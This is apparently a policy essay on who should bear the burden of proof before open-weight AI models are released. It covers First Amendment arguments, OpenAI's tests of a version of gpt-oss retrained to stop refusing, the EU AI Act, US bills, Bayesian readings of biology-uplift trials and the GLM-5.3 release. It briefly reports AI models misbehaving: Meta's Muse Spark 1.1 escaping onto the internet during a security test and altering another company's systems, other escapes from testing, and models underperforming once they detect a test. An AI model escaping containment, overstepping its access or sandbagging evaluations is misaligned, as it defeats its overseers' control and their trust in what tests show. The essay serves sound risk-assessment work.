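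Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disagrees. He regards a language model's weights as data representing a large body of human speech that its developers selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. A digital photograph is also an unreadable list of numbers until software decodes it, and nobody doubts that photographs can be speech. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. He notes that some national-security laws have survived this test.

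In 2024, CDT accepted that it might matter in court that people can't read weights, but suggested that weights could be more expressive than encryption code because of everything users can get out of them. Later work has leaned the other way. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, classify sharing weights as conduct.

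A ruling in February 2026 also helps those who would restrict. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send them to residents without a manufacturer's licence. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with "no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it had not alleged enough facts for the judges to tell what kind of code it had. Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, reported that the court refused to rehear the case in April, and the plaintiffs have since asked the Supreme Court to take it.

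Under that ruling, a publisher has to give the court reason to think the code is expressive before the government has to justify a restriction. A developer of open weights might manage this more easily than a gun company, since language models produce text and researchers study their weights. But no court has yet settled the question for weights.

Even if courts treat weights as speech, Mark and Scher think the government could require a licence for release. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and it would have to justify each refusal. They also point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training for two terrorist groups without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. On this view, which is favourable to regulation, the government still has the burden of persuasion,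 but it doesn't need the near-certainty that Stewart wanted.

The constitutional argument is weakest as a guide to policy outside the United States. It is also a poor measure of danger, because whether people can read a model's weights has little to do with how much harm the model can cause.

### What defenders of release would accept

Few of these writers want developers to release models without checking them. Brooks would, "if necessary", require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, and document a considered decision that took account of known and foreseeable risks. He sees few good objections to this and criticises large companies for resisting similar duties.

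CDT wants the government to develop ways to detect when a model starts to add serious risk. It favours rules on how people use models, and liability after publication, over licences. It also sees a legal difficulty with conditions like Brooks's, because judges might treat compulsory disclosure before publication as an informal prior restraint, though they might instead accept it as necessary to warn the government of a serious danger. Courts are still working out how much disclosure the law can require. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that in March 2026 a judge refused to suspend a California disclosure law that Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged, but warned that xAI might eventually win.

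Buytaert would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. The second requirement is hard to meet while most of the leading open models are Chinese, because an American ban may just send users to a foreign developer.

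Brooks's conditions would require developers to supply evidence, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants. The government would still have to prove that a restriction was justified. A developer with an alarming but inconclusive test result could record its reasons and publish the weights. Brooks does not say how much more confidence a regulator would need to block the release.

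## The argument that those who would release must show low risk

People who place the burden of proof on the developer would keep a model private after an alarming but inconclusive test, whereas Brooks would let the developer publish it. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also places the burden on developers, but it doesn't ask them to withdraw existing models, many of which may be low-risk. For a future model that crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, it suggests letting only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data.

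Supporters argue that developers should have to show low risk because they can produce the evidence most easily, they gain from releases whose harms fall on other people, and nobody can repair a mistake after release.

### Who has the evidence

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. Under the guidance, an organisation should take on the risk assessments for which it has substantially more information or capability than others in the chain from developer to user. This makes the developer responsible for assessing a new model's abilities. Developers should also set limits on acceptable risk, have testers attack the model, and use the findings in a "go/no-go" decision.

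This is a good reason to make developers test their models, but a weaker reason to rule against them when the tests are inconclusive. The Berkeley guidance leaves the final decision with the developer anyway. A developer who has to persuade a regulator has a reason to test gently, because a model looks safer when nobody has tried hard to bring out its dangerous abilities. Somebody else has to check how hard the developer tried.

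### Who gains and who pays

Companies publish weights partly for commercial reasons. *Beyond the Binary* mentions the hope of increasing demand for a company's other products. If a published model helps somebody attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm.

Suppose a release would bring $1 billion in benefits if the model is harmless and cost $9 billion if it is harmful. The public should want a restriction once the chance of harm passes 10 per cent. The developer, however, would keep $100 million of the benefits and pay only $10 million of the damage, so it expects to gain from release until the chance of harm reaches about 91 per cent. Between those two thresholds, the developer expects to profit from a release that the public should refuse.

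The same figures are also a reason to avoid a heavy burden of proof, because other people receive $900 million of the benefits. If the chance of harm is only 1 per cent, the release is worth $900 million to the public on average. But if proving this cost the developer $150 million in tests and delays, it would keep the model private. The gap between private and public interests is a good reason not to rely on the developer's judgment, but it does not show that the developer should pay for all the proof.

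### No second chance

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to get the evidence right before releasing them, including evidence about versions other people will make. *Beyond the Binary* notes that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Irreversibility makes mistakes worse and gives waiting some value of its own, but it isn't enough to justify requiring proof of low risk, since publishing a poem is irreversible too. It matters when the possible harm is serious, and a developer can reduce the problem by offering the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release.

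Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes a more modest demand. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that developers should be required to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less rigorously. His argument should appeal even to people who doubt that open models are more dangerous than closed ones, since he asks only for equal treatment.

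Developers can strip out an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did in 2025. This answers critics who say that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since 2019, for extra safety tests. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is a poor guide to what it can do once somebody has retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers instead retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might.

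OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version, which could use a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. OpenAI kept both versions private.

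The researchers compared these versions with three leading open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" under its safety policy. A capability is High if it adds significantly to existing routes to severe harm, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

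On OpenAI's four biology tests, the strengthened gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was clearly ahead of the open models on one test, slightly ahead on another and about level with the best of them on the other two. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

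The extra hacking practice made little difference. The strengthened model scored below o3 on professional-level security puzzles, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to reach a 75 per cent success rate. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

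The study may overstate the risk of releasing gpt-oss in some ways and understate it in others. The researchers did not strengthen the other open models, so gpt-oss's lead over them was probably smaller than the results suggested. OpenAI reported that on most of the biology tests, at least one ordinary open model scored close to the strengthened gpt-oss. But the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a resourceful attacker might have got more out of the model. Some of the scores also had margins of error several points wide.

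### Who checked the evidence

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, including five of the six it considered urgent.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to explain clearly what would qualify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them. The thresholds matter here because o3 had already beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in laboratory procedures. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close the strengthened gpt-oss came to High.

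METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI produced the evidence, set the standard and decided that the evidence met it. The study is a good example of a developer carrying the burden of production, but nobody outside the company held OpenAI to a burden of persuasion.

### What a safety case would contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms. *Beyond the Binary* recommends assessing open releases with the UK AI Security Institute's version, which links precise claims to evidence through explicit arguments.

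The safety case for a closed model can rely partly on filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts. An open-weight developer cannot rely on these and has to argue mainly from what the model can do after an attacker has modified it.

The case should start with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as that publishing the weights will not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than a stated amount. It should then specify the attackers it assumes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to record these assumptions before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, so that nobody can choose attackers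 that favour release after seeing the results.

The developer must next provide evidence about the model's abilities, with reasons to believe that the testers drew out nearly as much as an attacker could. The developer must also explain how test scores relate to real harm. The gpt-oss study is weak on this point because most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack.

The safety case should also cover existing models and tools, since they determine how much risk the release adds. It should cover future ones too, because a closed-model developer can revise its safety case every few months, but an open-weight developer has to allow in advance for better tools and cheaper retraining. The developer should also publish the threshold it used and let outsiders challenge the argument.

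OpenAI's work on gpt-oss would supply much of the evidence about abilities and a reasonable comparison with other models, but not the published threshold or an argument about the following years. The study also left out some plausible actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes its own version for others to build on.

### How often developers do this

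Most developers have provided much less evidence. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing a maliciously retrained version before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

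The broadest count, from the American research organisation RAND, is *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). It reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, using four criteria designed for the particular risks of open weights, which evaluations of closed models tend to miss. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

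*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also calls for worst-case testing before release and describes it as uncommon. Stephen Casper helped write this document, the RAND review and the March paper, so the three are not independent.

A missing test doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. If governments had required all four RAND criteria, 36 of the 37 families would have had to wait, including many that may be harmless. But developers who face no penalty for skipping a test will often skip it, so the number that met the criteria voluntarily is a poor guide to how many could meet them if required.

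### Can a developer prove a negative?

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If so, a developer who must prove safety cannot do so with current tests.

The burden need not require certainty. If the threshold for restriction is a 10 per cent chance of serious harm, the developer has to show that the chance is lower. People often prove negatives to this kind of standard. A defendant with a good alibi shows that he did not commit the crime, and a drug company shows that a serious side effect is rare. Tests are most reassuring when a model fails by a wide margin. The strengthened gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack without hints, so a slightly better attacker would probably not have changed the result.

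Those margins shrink as models improve. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that a clear answer about its next danger threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then perform below their real ability.

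For the most capable models, requiring developers to show low risk may amount to a ban on release until testing improves. Supporters may think a ban is right, but they should weigh all its drawbacks, which are much greater than the expense of running some tests.

### Risk that rises in small steps

A developer can also meet the burden too easily by comparing its model with the latest releases. Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI's comparison relied on "a moving target". New models appeared even during the study, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

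Releases that each add little risk can together take open models past a dangerous level, so Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk. If a test score of 80 marked the dangerous level, a regulator could refuse any model above 80, however little risk it adds, or measure every release against the models available on a fixed date. Under either rule, if a foreign developer has already published a model that scores 81, refusing an equivalent American one loses its benefits and prevents little harm. A ceiling works well only if it covers all the leading developers.

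MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the American market, and using that as leverage in talks with China. He also thinks a ban would be easier to enforce than critics claim, because hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would have to obey it. That would keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary businesses. It would do less to stop a determined attacker, and MacCarthy's comparison with gun control is weak here because a model, unlike a gun, can be copied at almost no cost.

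### Does the burden favour closed companies?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its best internal training methods, which a university or small company doesn't have. If only the richest companies can afford to prove that a model is safe, a few of them may end up controlling the technology. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter argue that such concentration would weaken competition and create single points of failure.

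Governments can exempt less capable models, have their own institutes run the expensive tests, or limit what they demand. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises a framework, which the security company's chief executive helped to write, that requires any mandatory evaluation to be suitable, necessary and balanced against its cost to the developer. A test that takes months and gives the regulator almost no information would not meet those criteria.

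Closed-model developers would still have some advantage, because they can add monitoring or restrict access after a bad test result and open-weight developers can't. This advantage reflects a real difference in risk rather than a bias in the rule, provided that the closed-model developers' controls work. Those controls sometimes fail, and some of the most serious escapes from testing in the summer of 2026 involved closed models. A fair rule would require closed-model developers to show that their controls work.

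### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The European Union's AI Act already places part of the burden of proof on developers through a rebuttable presumption, which is treated as true until someone disproves it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it classifies models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, but the classification stands if the Commission is not convinced.

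The Commission can therefore start from a number that is fairly easy to check, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, though, and the Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

A developer who fails to rebut the presumption can still publish the weights without asking permission, but it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Open-weight developers can be exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless their model poses systemic risk. The Commission can demand further protective measures only if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", so it bears some of the burden of proof. It can also ask a developer to recall a model, though a recall does little once people have copied the weights.

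These duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers from August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

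### Bills in the United States

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in changing the default, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called in September for independent monitors inside AI companies.

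The FRONTIER Act began as a lighter proposal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which required independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version adds the blocking power but sets no binding federal safety standards. The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, so developers would bear more of the costs their models create for the public.

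Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm), and override state AI laws.

If the government can only block releases, a developer may publish unless officials intervene in time, which for open weights means before the first download. If the developer needs approval, the weights stay private until the regulator agrees. Even then, the burden could be light or heavy, depending on how much evidence the regulator requires.

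## What a lack of evidence of harm can show

Finding no evidence of a harm counts against it only to the degree that people would have expected to find some if the harm were real. An X-ray that shows no break is good evidence that a leg isn't broken, because a break would nearly always show up. Seeing nothing wrong at a glance through trousers is poor evidence, since a broken leg often looks much like a sound one.

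Developers will cite studies that found no danger, whether they need approval to publish weights or can already publish freely and face a proposed restriction. In both cases, officials need to know how likely the studies were to find a danger if one existed.

### From a null result to a probability

A null result is a study outcome that finds no clear effect. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a null result should change an estimate of risk. The probability that a model is dangerous, after a null result, is the share of all possible null results that would come from dangerous models. If *H* means that the model gives serious uplift and *N* means that the study finds nothing, then

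P(*H* | *N*) = P(*N* | *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*N* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*N* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)],

where P(*H* | *N*) is the probability of *H* given *N*.

The calculation needs a starting estimate, P(*H*), and the study's statistical power and false-positive rate. Statistical power is the probability that the study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The false-positive rate is the probability that it reports an effect when there is none.

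Suppose analysts start with a 20 per cent probability that a model gives serious uplift, and the study has 60 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are not. The study would miss 80 of the dangerous models and correctly clear 760 of the others. It would return 840 null results, of which 80 (9.5 per cent) would be wrong.

| | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models cleared | Probability of serious uplift after a null result |
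|---|---|---|---|
| No study | – | – | 20% |
| Study with 20% power | 160 | 760 | 17% |
| Study with 60% power | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Study with 90% power | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

People may say there is "no evidence of uplift" in all four cases, but the estimate should not change without a study, should barely fall after a weak one, and should fall a long way after a strong one. If the threshold for restriction is 10 per cent, the weak study leaves the estimate well above it and the strong one takes it well below. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the estimate stays above it even after the strong study, which would need a power of about 96 per cent to bring it down to the threshold.

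Null results from several weak studies can add up. Five independent studies with 20 per cent power, all with null results, would lower the probability to about 9.6 per cent, about as much as a null result from one study with 60 per cent power. They would lower it much less if they shared a flaw, such as leaving the model's safeguards in place.

A positive result from a weak study can still be alarming. With 20 per cent power, a positive result would raise the probability of danger from 20 to 50 per cent, while a null result would lower it only to 17. Someone who favours restriction can therefore consistently worry about a positive result from a weak study and give little weight to a null one. But nobody can consistently treat every positive result as a warning and every null result as worthless, because if a study is equally likely to find nothing whether or not the danger is real, its positive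 results are worthless too.

### Two studies from early 2024

Two early experiments on biological risk show how much uncertainty can remain after a null result. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which twelve teams of three had seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. Eight teams had a language model and the internet, and four had only the internet. Experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

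The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from about 1.25 points worse to 0.80 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a difference of about one point, but judging by the scatter of the scores, it would have detected a difference that size only about half the time.

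The low quality of all the plans is more reassuring than the small difference between the groups. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, so a gain of 0.80 points would have raised their average to 4.3, and the scale describes a plan that scores 4 as having multiple flaws.

However, the models tested were from the summer of 2023 and had their safeguards on, and one refused many of the teams' detailed questions. Mouton and colleagues did not test retrained models or models without safeguards, both of which an attacker could make from open weights. They concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. The comparison of scores alone does not support so strong a claim, but they also relied on the chat logs. They added that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

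OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published days later, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks, which experts marked out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

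GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that neither difference was statistically significant. It gave no confidence interval in the text and said that a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects, which makes "at most" hard to justify.

OpenAI's finding of no significant effect also depended on how many tests it ran. The researchers compared the groups on five measures, including completeness and speed, across five tasks. Twenty tests with a 5 per cent false-positive rate will produce about one false positive on average even if there is no real effect, so researchers often require stronger evidence from each test when they run many. OpenAI did this, and no difference met the stricter threshold. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy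 would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

The correction is standard practice, but it reduces statistical power. Douglas made the same point about strict tests for dioxin, and OpenAI acknowledged that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI also had an unusual reason to keep the sample small, since every participant would learn something about biological threats. The result is better described as weak evidence of a modest uplift than as evidence of no uplift.

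### The 2026 laboratory trial

Both studies judged written answers, but someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. By early 2025 the models' written answers had become very good. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

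*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that stood in for skills a malicious beginner would need. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models with certain safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

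The main outcome was finishing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would succeed, and a trial of this size would have had high power at rates like those. At the rate they saw, they estimated that the trial had 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and 73 per cent power to detect a tripling of the odds.

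If we apply Bayes' rule to those figures, again starting from 20 per cent, the null result lowers the probability of a doubling to about 14 per cent and the probability of a tripling to about 7 per cent. A study's power depends on the size of the effect, so anyone who calls a study strong or weak should say which effect size they mean.

The other results lean towards a small benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, the trial does not show that the models made no difference.

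Studies that measure different outcomes can get very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This finding doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The laboratory result would therefore wrongly reassure us about someone who lacks only the digital skills.

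Two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), distrust the reassuring results altogether. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they warn that flawed assessments "may create a false sense of security" by overrating the importance of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. They held technical conversations with three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged the guidance accurate. This shows that good advice was available, but not how much further people get with it than without it. Hong and colleagues made that comparison with newer models and found no clear improvement in completion. Their participants were beginners, however, so the result is little evidence of how much a trained biologist would gain.

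### Showing that an effect is small

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can show that it is too small to matter. They first choose a margin, the largest effect they would accept as harmless, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Regulators use a version of this test for generic drugs, whose makers must show that the difference in absorption between the generic and the original is within fixed limits.

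For uplift, the hard part is choosing the margin, because someone has to decide how much extra success among beginners is dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one of the few available figures. Its forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

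The interval in Hong and colleagues' trial ends at 2.62, so the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make such beginners five times as likely to complete the core tasks. It passes if the margin is a fivefold increase in success but not if the margin is a doubling, which the interval does not rule out. Most people would probably want a margin well below five, since even doubling the chance of an outbreak would be harmful.

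What to do after a trial like this depends on who has the burden of proof. If people who want to restrict the models have it, they must show that the models help, and this trial can't show that because the interval includes no effect. If the burden is on people who want to release them, they must show that any help is below the margin. They would also fail if a doubling is what matters, since the interval includes a doubling.

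A larger trial could settle the question, but if only about 6 per cent of people finish, it would need roughly a thousand participants or more to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. It might be cheaper to run longer trials or use tasks that more people can complete, because a participant who succeeds adds far more information than one who fails when nearly everyone else does too.

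### Why results age

A study of one model is weaker evidence about the next one. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why the model group had done so badly.

One task required people to choose the right materials before they did any hands-on work. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had used a method and a combination of materials that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in that group as having requested the correct materials, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones.

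Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on stage, and wrong advice from the models contributed to it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Beginners who used them might do better, but someone would have to repeat the trial to find out how much better.

This makes it harder to cite the trial in favor of publishing a new open-weight model. The trial used only models released by August 2025. The best open model is only about three months behind the closed frontier, so people can now download models more capable than any the participants used.

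An old null result still has some value, but it has to be adjusted for what has changed since. Suppose a strong study has lowered the probability of serious uplift from last year's model to 2.6 per cent, and experts see a 15 per cent chance that this year's model provides serious uplift if last year's did not. The probability for the new model is then about 17 per cent (0.026 + 0.974 × 0.15), the same as after a weak study of the new model. Alarming results can also become outdated if defences improve.

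### Quiet months

Supporters of release can also point to the time that has passed without a disaster. As with the study, how much this shows depends on how likely such a quiet period would be if the danger were real.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the rate of an event could be when none has been observed. If no attack has happened in *n* months, the data are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/*n* attacks a month. After 24 months without an attack, the limit is about 3/24 a month, or one attack every eight months. The rule assumes that attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate *r*. The chance of seeing none in *n* months is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3.

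Two years without an attack are therefore strong evidence against frequent attacks but very weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose again that a model has a 20 per cent probability of being dangerous, and that a harmless model would lead to no attacks. If a dangerous model would lead to an attack every eight months on average, two years without one lower the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1 per cent. If a dangerous model would lead to an attack every twenty years on average, the probability falls only to about 18 per cent.

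The biological attacks that people fear are rare events. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of more than 200,000 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, of which 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Because large biological attacks were rare before language models existed, both sides of the debate over open-weight models would have predicted a couple of years without one. Fraud and hacking are common enough that a lack of observed harm from open models would be much stronger evidence of low risk, provided that investigators can tell when criminals have used one.

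A month should count towards *n* only if an attack could have happened in it and somebody would have noticed. If attackers need a year to prepare, only 12 of the first 24 months after a release count, and the limit rises to one attack every four months. If investigators recognise only a third of the attacks that involve a model, 24 months count as eight, and the true rate could be higher still. The same adjustments apply to the months since Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and to any years without a disaster that people cite against a forecaster who predicted one.

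The rate of attacks is unlikely to stay constant, because people improve the tools around a published model and learn to use it better. Even if it did, it would take sixty years without an attack to rule out a rate of one every twenty years with 95 per cent confidence.

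## The GLM-5.3 release as a test of both sides' predictions

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could build attacks on software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. Some had warned that a freely available model with that ability would be very dangerous, and others had called the warnings exaggerated. Both sides could now check their predictions against what happened.

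### What people predicted in April

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) was more measured, forecasting that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would probably increase "over the next months".

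Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought much of this was overblown. The newsletter's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* recalls similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, both of which passed. Lambert expected open models to take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory could do. He also thought few attackers could afford to run a model like Mythos. He guessed that an 8-trillion-parameter model would need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day.

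But Lambert was less sure than the title suggests. He accepted that hacking might turn out to be a "red line" for open text models. He did not know how bad computer security was, or how much defenders could fix with a few months of private access to Mythos.

### Two weeks' notice

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners would test the model in controlled environments while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits, Z.ai measured 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 24.4 per cent for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.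 The best closed models scored about 77 per cent.

Z.ai had an interest in a high score because it sells access to its models as well as publishing them. Japan's AI Safety Institute later checked the same ability and also found that it had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

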